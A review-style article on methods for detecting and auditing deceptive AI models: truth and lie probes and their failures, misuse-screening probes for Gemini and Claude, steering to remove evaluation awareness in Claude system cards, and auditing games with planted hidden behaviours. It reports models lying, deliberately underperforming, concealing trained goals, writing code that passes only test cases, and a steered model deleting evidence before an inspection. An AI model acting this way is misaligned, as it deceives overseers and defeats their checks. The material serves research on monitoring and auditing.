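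Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. For instance, a probe that detected whether the words in a sentence often occur together would give similar scores to a statement and its negation. They acknowledge that more training on negations would probably help, and later researchers did include them. But sentences in use can differ from the training data in many other ways, and negation is just one that the researchers happened to think of.

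### The 96% result and its correction

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested a linear probe on deceptive replies that a model writes itself, rather than on isolated statements. They trained the probe on pairs of texts in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over all its words. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate.

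In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to replicate this result. They could reproduce the figure only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the method described in the original paper. The paper's threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The code instead pooled the scores of individual words from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of the words exceeded.

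These thresholds can differ because a long reply adds more words to the pool than a short one. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 100 low-scoring words each, and two other replies have a single high-scoring word each. The two high-scoring words are a tiny fraction of the pool, so a threshold set by words would be low and would flag both short replies, which are 2% of all replies, twice the intended rate.

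With the threshold set by replies, the true positive rate on the role-play test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, giving a false positive rate above the stated 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught. Catching 73% of lies at a 1% false positive rate is still far better than chance, but this figure also assumes that the replies labelled as deceptive really were.

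### Knowing what a model believes

Chughtai, who had worked on the 2025 probe, later co-wrote a critique of how researchers test such probes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve a goal by making somebody believe something false. To label an example of it, researchers have to judge the model's beliefs and aims, which nobody can observe directly.

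Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this model might miss one that deceives intentionally, and a good detector of intentional deception might be right to ignore this model.

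Role-play causes another difficulty, because it is the easiest way to get an honest chatbot to say false things. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether a facility is secure after a breach that the agent wants to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and calm expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like these, it often said an AI safety researcher. The benchmark counts the reply as dishonest, but Gemini may have been playing a character, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone.

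A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A tester who compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with its usual answer would record a lie. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have believed the prompt, in which case the answer was honest. By contrast, with secret-agent prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini.

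A simpler approach is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Smith and colleagues think this makes examples easier to collect, but the tester still has to establish what the model believes. The approach also misses some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A truth probe could classify such statements with perfect accuracy and still not flag the deception.

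Another option is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they reply. If the reasoning includes a plan to deceive, the label is fairly clear. But this method labels every unwritten deception as honest. A probe might then learn to detect talk of deception, and the test would not show that it misses lies the model never wrote about. Smith and colleagues give high priority to detectors that catch both written and unwritten deception, and they warn that more capable models may learn not to write down their plans to deceive.

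### Testing detectors on prompted and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tried to build a better test. They first looked at seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The creators of one family had said that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

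Many of the organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which proved unreliable when asked about itself. Before any such training, it answered 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions by claiming hidden goals or similar behaviour that nobody had trained into it. A tester therefore can't be sure that a false answer from an organism built on this model is a lie, or that a confession reflects the secret it was trained to keep.

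They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows the 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The "did you lie?" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects after the reply, and looks for a pattern in how probable the model finds each answer. It doesn't use activations.
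- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought and rates its confidence that the model lied.

They set the thresholds of the first three to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

In the first test, a prompt told or encouraged the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues took quiz questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and paired them with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct orders. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because people most want to monitor capable models. However, some prompts used role-play, which makes some labels uncertain, and Cooney and colleagues recommend the test mainly for comparing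 detectors.

For the second test, they trained 13 model organisms on two versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Four of these were adapted from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. One organism makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. Another has learned that the user is a woman. If she asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine verb form. If she asks whether it knows her gender, its reasoning again includes the fact that she is female, but it replies that it doesn't know.

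To make an organism, the researchers wrote a prompt that described the behaviour and collected the model's reasoning and replies to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited these, and the researchers then trained the first model on the edited text without the prompt. They kept only test replies whose chain of thought clearly showed the belief. Because training had also shaped the chain of thought, they gave some organisms new tasks that needed the belief but didn't mention it. The gender organisms built on the newer Qwen used the intended gender 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older one. On disguised maths problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. A model can often give a suitable answer without using its secret, so these figures don't need to reach 100%.

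The table shows how the detectors' median results changed from prompted to trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe classified replies hardly better than chance, although its AUC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies above honest replies. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold. An operator could get better results with a different threshold, but would need known lies of the same kind to choose it.

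The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model without the special training and gave it the original prompt about the user's gender, which instructed it to tell the same lies. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so the training probably caused its failure on the trained model organisms.

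The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it reads the chain of thought, and the researchers had selected replies in which the belief was visible there. They acknowledge this bias and a circularity behind it. A tester must detect a model's real belief to prove that it is lying, so the test can include only lies that some method can already catch. The results also come from two closely related models and one way of instilling lies, and nobody trained the organisms to evade the detectors. Lies that arise in other ways could be easier or harder to find.

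### What the probes detect instead

The drop on trained lies doesn't show what the probes had learned to detect instead of lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) investigates this by testing eight earlier probes on 8,916 replies from three models. In half of the replies, the model plays a character who denies established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*. In the other half, it answers the same questions correctly in the role of an ordinary assistant.

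Most of the probes separated the two halves well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could do this by detecting the prompt that sets up the character, since every false reply followed such a prompt and no true reply did. The researchers therefore put the character's prompt before the true replies too. The AUC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked true replies as more dishonest than false ones.

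They then built three tests for confounders, properties that usually accompany truth in training data and that a probe might learn by mistake. In each test, they reversed the usual relationship:

- Likelihood: true answers are usually the ones a model is most likely to give. Here the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples, so a wrong answer becomes more likely.
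- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows AUCs in Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers designed. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

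| What the probe learned from | Both replies after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The answer to "did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
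| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below chance on compliance, and the exception got every pair wrong on persona belief. A probe that responds to disobedience could look like a good lie detector in ordinary use, because developers train chatbots to be honest, so lying is usually disobedient. But it would miss a lie that someone had ordered the model to tell.

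It is disputable whether the flat-earther's claims are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because a user would be misled either way. In Smith and colleagues' view, a probe that does not flag role-play might be correct. This objection is weaker for the compliance test, where the model has no character to play and gives a false answer to plain arithmetic.

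The new probe was also trained on simple facts, but some of its training prompts ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so obeying them meant saying something false. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, since the researchers had designed the data to remove those confounders. Its AUC on the role-play replies is more impressive, at 0.90 or higher in all three models. Other confounders probably remain, however. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the other models, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests, yet its AUC was only 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

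### Liars' Bench and the newest results

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. In some datasets, a model tries to convince a user that it is human, hides insider trading, or denies knowing the user's gender. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

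In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to improve on this with more varied training data and several kinds of probe. They tested the probes on four of the datasets, at two depths in one model. Each kind of probe had an average AUC between 0.41 and 0.48, no better than guessing (0.5). More flexible probes helped only in some cases, and probes trained on SAE latents did about as well as those trained on ordinary activations.

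A probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, so the activations contain something that separates lies from honest replies within a dataset. But the probe can use any accidental difference between the two groups, including their subject matter, so its score doesn't prove that the model has a general signal for lying.

The labels in these tests are also uncertain. In one dataset, a model chooses a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question, supposedly to avoid helping with a weapon. Cooney and colleagues used another language model to check the replies from Llama 3.3 70B, and the checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers to questions whose official answer was wrong.

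The hardest dataset includes replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Such a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so a reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model is lying. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies were not. Labeling a reply a lie whenever it denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.92 and requires no access to the model.

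They also ran a null test with 1,000 random directions in Llama's activations. On this dataset, one in 40 had an AUC above 0.926, so a researcher who tried several probes and reported an AUC of 0.9 would have shown very little.

For a fairer test, they kept only the replies that were exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Directions based on deceptive and honest characters had AUCs of about 0.72, within the range of the random directions (up to 0.733). A direction designed to detect knowledge did better, at 0.79. They found it by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It also beat the random directions in Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Even in Llama, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly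 reflect the questions.

When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies in any model. They also scored their main detector on data from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition, where it would have come 16th out of 30. A standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions would have come fifth. The top entries used more active methods, such as having the model suspected of lying judge its own transcript.

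Access to activations can still help an investigator. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on Liars' Bench data while varying how much of the model the detector could see. Access to the layer nearest the output made a large difference, and deeper access added little. When they tested the detectors on kinds of lies missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help.

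### Two hopes and the cost of false alarms

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools in an investigation. Even a detector that picks up a signal accompanying misbehaviour, rather than lying itself, can help investigators decide where to look. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. A company could then use such a claim to argue that the model is safe.

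*Did you lie?* judges the strong hope to be well out of reach and the weak one still plausible. Even on prompted lies, the best probe for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. An online summary with the same title gives 0.84 for Kimi K2.6, another of the strongest models. The study suggests training detectors on many different model organisms and reading several layers at once.

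A model might also learn to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to read knowledge that a model conceals, and includes a model trained to evade the method. The paper recommends using the method as one of several checks in an audit. A model that evades one check may not evade the others.

A flag is also less useful when lies are rare. Suppose an operator runs a probe on 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. The table compares the 2025 probe's original and corrected detection rates.

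| | 96% of lies detected | 73.2% of lies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 96 | 73 |
| Lies missed | 4 | 27 |
| Honest replies flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are lies | about 9% | about 7% |

The correction raises the number of missed lies from 4 to 27 but barely changes the share of flags that mark actual lies, because false alarms far outnumber lies in both cases. For most flags to mark actual lies, the operator would need a much lower false positive rate, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would also miss more lies.

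Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged replies. If the system blocks them all, it blocks about ten honest replies for each lie at the original detection rate, and nearly fourteen at the corrected one. If a person reviews them instead, that person reads about 1,100 replies rather than 100,000, and those 1,100 include most of the lies.

The numbers look much better in an audit where the investigator already suspects the model and asks it directly about a hidden goal. If 100 of 200 replies are lies, the same probe flags 73 lies and one honest reply. But this calculation assumes that the detection rate and the 1% false positive rate stay the same for the new questions. Cooney and colleagues asked the trained organisms direct questions of this kind, with thresholds set on ordinary replies, and the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52.

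## Probes and steering in companies' safety decisions

Screening requests for misuse is easier to test than lie detection because testers don't have to establish what the model believes. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both developed probes for misuse screening, and Google runs such probes in its Gemini products. Anthropic also uses steering and other interpretability methods to audit new models before release, but auditors have much less independent knowledge of the right answer in these audits.

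### Cheap screening

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still comply with some. A second language model can also screen each request. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. A probe adds almost nothing because it reads activations that the main model already computes.

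In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The better linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. They also tried using a probe to clear requests that looked safe and a large classifier to check the rest. This two-stage system cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

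Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took on requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to screen, because security staff and students ask very similar questions for good reasons. The researchers designed the test so that the probes would meet unfamiliar data:

- **Training:** short prompts and conversations of several turns, including ordinary traffic, harmless security questions and attacks.
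- **Validation:** short ordinary prompts and short attacks only. The researchers used these to set each probe's threshold.
- **Test:** new examples of all the training types, plus very long prompts and attacks disguised in ways that the training data did not contain.

The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. Ordinary traffic in the training set came from one Google product, and in the other two sets it came from another. The test set consisted entirely of coding prompts, which the validation set excluded. A threshold therefore had to work on data unlike the data used to choose it, and several of the lie detectors had failed on such data.

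To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates,

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. The weight w was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary prompts count most because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

### When the prompt is a million words long

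Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or word fragments), enough for several complete software projects. The researchers built long test prompts by surrounding a request with public code. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (200 − 180) / 200 = 0.1, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe lets the request through.

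An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights that favour the more informative tokens, but it still missed 87.88% of the long attacks. One probe that used the single highest token score instead of an average missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. A long harmless prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a high score on any one of them can cause a false alarm.

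The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summing over j = t − 9, …, t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is its learned weight. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents distant harmless text from diluting the score of a harmful passage. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

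Anthropic had tried a different repair, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. On Google's data, that method caught 98% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security. A repair that works on one company's data may need to be retested on another's.

### Against a language model

The table compares three probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads each request and gives a verdict.

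| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
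| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe performs close to Flash overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It misses about twice as many attacks as Flash when they span several turns or take the form of a story. According to the paper's text, one variant of the probe outperformed every language model tested, but the paper's results show a weighted error of 2.50% for that variant, which is higher than Flash's.

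The weighted error in the bottom row can be misleading on its own. The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, yet its weighted error is only 6.18%, because false alarms on ordinary prompts dominate the score.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. In this cascade, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of all requests. If checking a request with a language model costs as much as answering it, checking 8% of requests adds about 8% to the bill, while checking all of them doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a weaker classifier can improve a stronger one, which they attributed to the two making different mistakes.

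The cascade's advantage over Flash is uncertain, since the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The evidence that the selected probe beats the older designs is much stronger. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and when they repeatedly resampled those runs, the selected probe beat each older design more than 99% of the time. They could not distinguish its performance from that of the other leading designs.

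They list further limits. The probes read only the user's input, so they can't catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt. The main tests cover only cyberattacks, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Determined attackers remain a problem for both probes and language models.

### Why this job was easier to test

Cybersecurity experts had written and labelled many of the test prompts, so Kramár and colleagues could count errors. Some labels are debatable, but anyone can reread the disputed text.

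A language model could also do the misuse probe's job on the same prompts. For steering with sparse autoencoders, the alternative was a sentence in the prompt, which worked better and was simpler to use. But a misuse probe doesn't have to be more accurate than a language model to be useful. If it is nearly as accurate at a tiny fraction of the cost, a company can afford to screen every request and spend some of the savings on a second check of doubtful ones.

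Like other detectors, the probe doesn't need to be faithful. If it responds to hacking vocabulary instead of harmful intent, that will show up as false alarms on the harmless security questions.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before a model's release, auditors try to predict how it will behave in new situations. They usually place it in an invented scenario where it has an opportunity to do something wrong. If the model treats the scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

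Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's safety testing, describes 100 such scenarios. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's secret techniques with students. It learns from company emails that an inspection is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took a harmful action in none of the scenarios, while the previous model, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's replies included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

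To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic subtracted directions linked to evaluation awareness from the model's activations at every token. Ten of the 14 directions it tried were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

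Subtracting any of the 14 steering vectors made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective vectors, the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 8–9%. With most of the others, it rose to between 1% and 5% or did not rise at all. The often-cited rise to about 8% therefore comes from the strongest results among many attempts, each on 100 prompts.

The effect also varied between tests. Harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a test about financial crime. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's good behaviour was not just a response to being tested.

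### Does the steered model stand in for the real one?

Nobody outside the audit will use the steered model, so its behaviour matters only if removing the signs of a test makes the model act as it would in a real situation, without changing much else.

As its main control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the ten chosen ones, to check whether any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave. The random latents reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen ones did, and led to no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the choice of latent mattered, but weaker evidence for the four directions from prompt pairs, because their strengths were not matched to those of the controls. Anthropic had also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output.

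A comparison with random latents can't rule out a more specific side effect. A direction might combine awareness of tests with something like ethical caution, so that subtracting it removes both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, given the labels and the wording of the prompts, but couldn't exclude it. In the scenario with the students, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic noted that unsteered models rarely misbehave with so little reflection in these scenarios, and that the steering might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

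Anthropic also collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, without steering, and checked whether the activity of four of the latents predicted which replies would be harmful. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activity predicted harmfulness slightly better than chance. The latents therefore seem to be somewhat connected to the model's ordinary behaviour, though they explain little of it.

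*Tim Hua's Shortform* also describes a test of steering on models that Hua and his colleagues had trained to behave differently in tests and in real use, so the correct result was known in advance. Steering made these models show their real-use behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have produced test behaviour. The method can therefore work when the difference was deliberately trained into a model, but such a difference may be easier to switch off than one that developed during ordinary training.

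The 8% figure could therefore be too high, if side effects of steering caused some of the misbehaviour, or too low, if steering did not fully remove evaluation awareness. It also isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use, since the scenarios were designed to elicit misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded only that awareness of tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour, and that even the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4. The system card recommends making such audits a standard part of testing before release.

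### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models and got different results. Hua reports that steering Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its mentions of tests but had little effect on harmful behaviour. He suggests that changes in training had made the model's behaviour depend less on whether it thought it was being tested. But the same result could appear if steering had suppressed the remarks without reducing the model's awareness of being tested. Hua would have steered harder, until the remarks stopped completely. A reader of his post objected that this might only stop the model from voicing its suspicions.

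This ambiguity matters more for a release decision than the uncertainty about the 8%. A company has a reason to run more realistic tests if steering raises the rate of misbehaviour. If the rate stays the same, the company may be reassured, even though the result doesn't show whether the steering worked as intended.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a different control, which included directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Three directions related to evaluation awareness produced moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, while the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The experiment used an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released to its partners.

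The controls were less reassuring in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, reports steering with three awareness directions and five controls on 200 scenarios. Only one of the awareness directions, derived from prompts about behaving differently when observed, both reduced mentions of tests and clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The controls' effects on misaligned behaviour were "of comparable or smaller magnitude". Some of the increase may therefore come from steering itself, although the controls did not consistently reduce mentions of tests.

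One of the other two directions contrasts an assistant "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation". It had no effect on Mythos 5 beyond the noise of the controls, although a direction built from the same pair of prompts had led Sonnet 4.5 to delete the files. Researchers outside Anthropic had found that this direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic found the same in its own experiments.

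Measuring evaluation awareness has been difficult too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, which puts activations into words as an activation oracle does. A grader found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in audits, and in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from ordinary coding work inside the company. The coding work is a useful null test, because a method that flagged awareness everywhere would have failed it. But a probe built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

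Anthropic compared three measures of whether Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested: a probe, a verbalizer and the model's own answer when asked how likely that was. All three separated audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be mostly noise. Anthropic also lacked transcripts of real situations with stakes as high as those in its audits, so it couldn't tell whether the model would suspect a test there as well. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

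### Blind tests with human auditors

When researchers steer a real model to reduce its awareness of being evaluated, they have no known answer to check their results against. Auditing games provide one, because one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This showed that people could succeed without knowing the answer in advance, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to their success.

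*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that were deliberately underperforming. A single team examined ten models and couldn't identify the underperforming ones from their inputs and outputs alone. SAEs and probes looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game had ended and the answers were known. They warn that this success is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. An analyst who knows the answers can recognise the one relevant latent among many irrelevant ones.

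People also can't play the same game twice. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game devised by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, though most of their results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into some models with documents that described it and into others with conversations that showed it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The weaker of two methods rewarded replies that concealed it, and the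 stronger one also penalised replies that revealed it.

The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another language model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. It used no activations. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

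Five tools used activations: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which reads activations from a middle layer as if the model were about to turn them into words. The table shows how their average success rate differed from that of chat alone, in percentage points.

| How the behaviour was trained in | Weaker secrecy training | Stronger secrecy training |
|---|---|---|
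| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations showing it | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The tools helped on the easiest models and hurt slightly on the hardest. A company that tested them only on the models in the top left cell would have concluded that they work. Nobody knows which cell, if any, resembles a future model with a flaw its developers didn't plant.

Individual successes were easy to find within these averages. For example, on the model trained to be sceptical about AI regulation, in the version that used documents and weaker secrecy training, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. A case study comparing only these two results would look convincing, but it would omit that two of the tools that used no activations each succeeded in 15 of 16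 attempts on the same model.

Steering towards honesty did worst, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating it. Auditors could tell that these confessions were false because they knew which behaviours had been planted. In an audit of a real model, such a confession might be mistaken for a real finding. The result shows that steering can produce evidence of a flaw that isn't there, but it doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness, which use other directions and judge actions instead of confessions.

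Some of the failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE latents about the format of programming competitions gave the agent a fair clue, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also far from the strongest model available, and a better one, human or artificial, might make more of such clues. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model's activations, which may make these models easier to audit than ones whose flaws developed more gradually.

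### What the tools add to reading the transcript

A stronger investigator was available by August 2026, when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested activation oracles, verbalizers and SAEs on behaviour that nobody had planted (*Would This Change Your Answer?*). They chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the company was testing the kind of tools it uses in its own system cards.

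An automated system first looked for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and proposed a change to the prompt that might prevent it. It then ran the model 30 times on the changed prompt to see whether the behaviour became more or less common. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict this measured result from the transcript, either without tools or with five uses of one of them.

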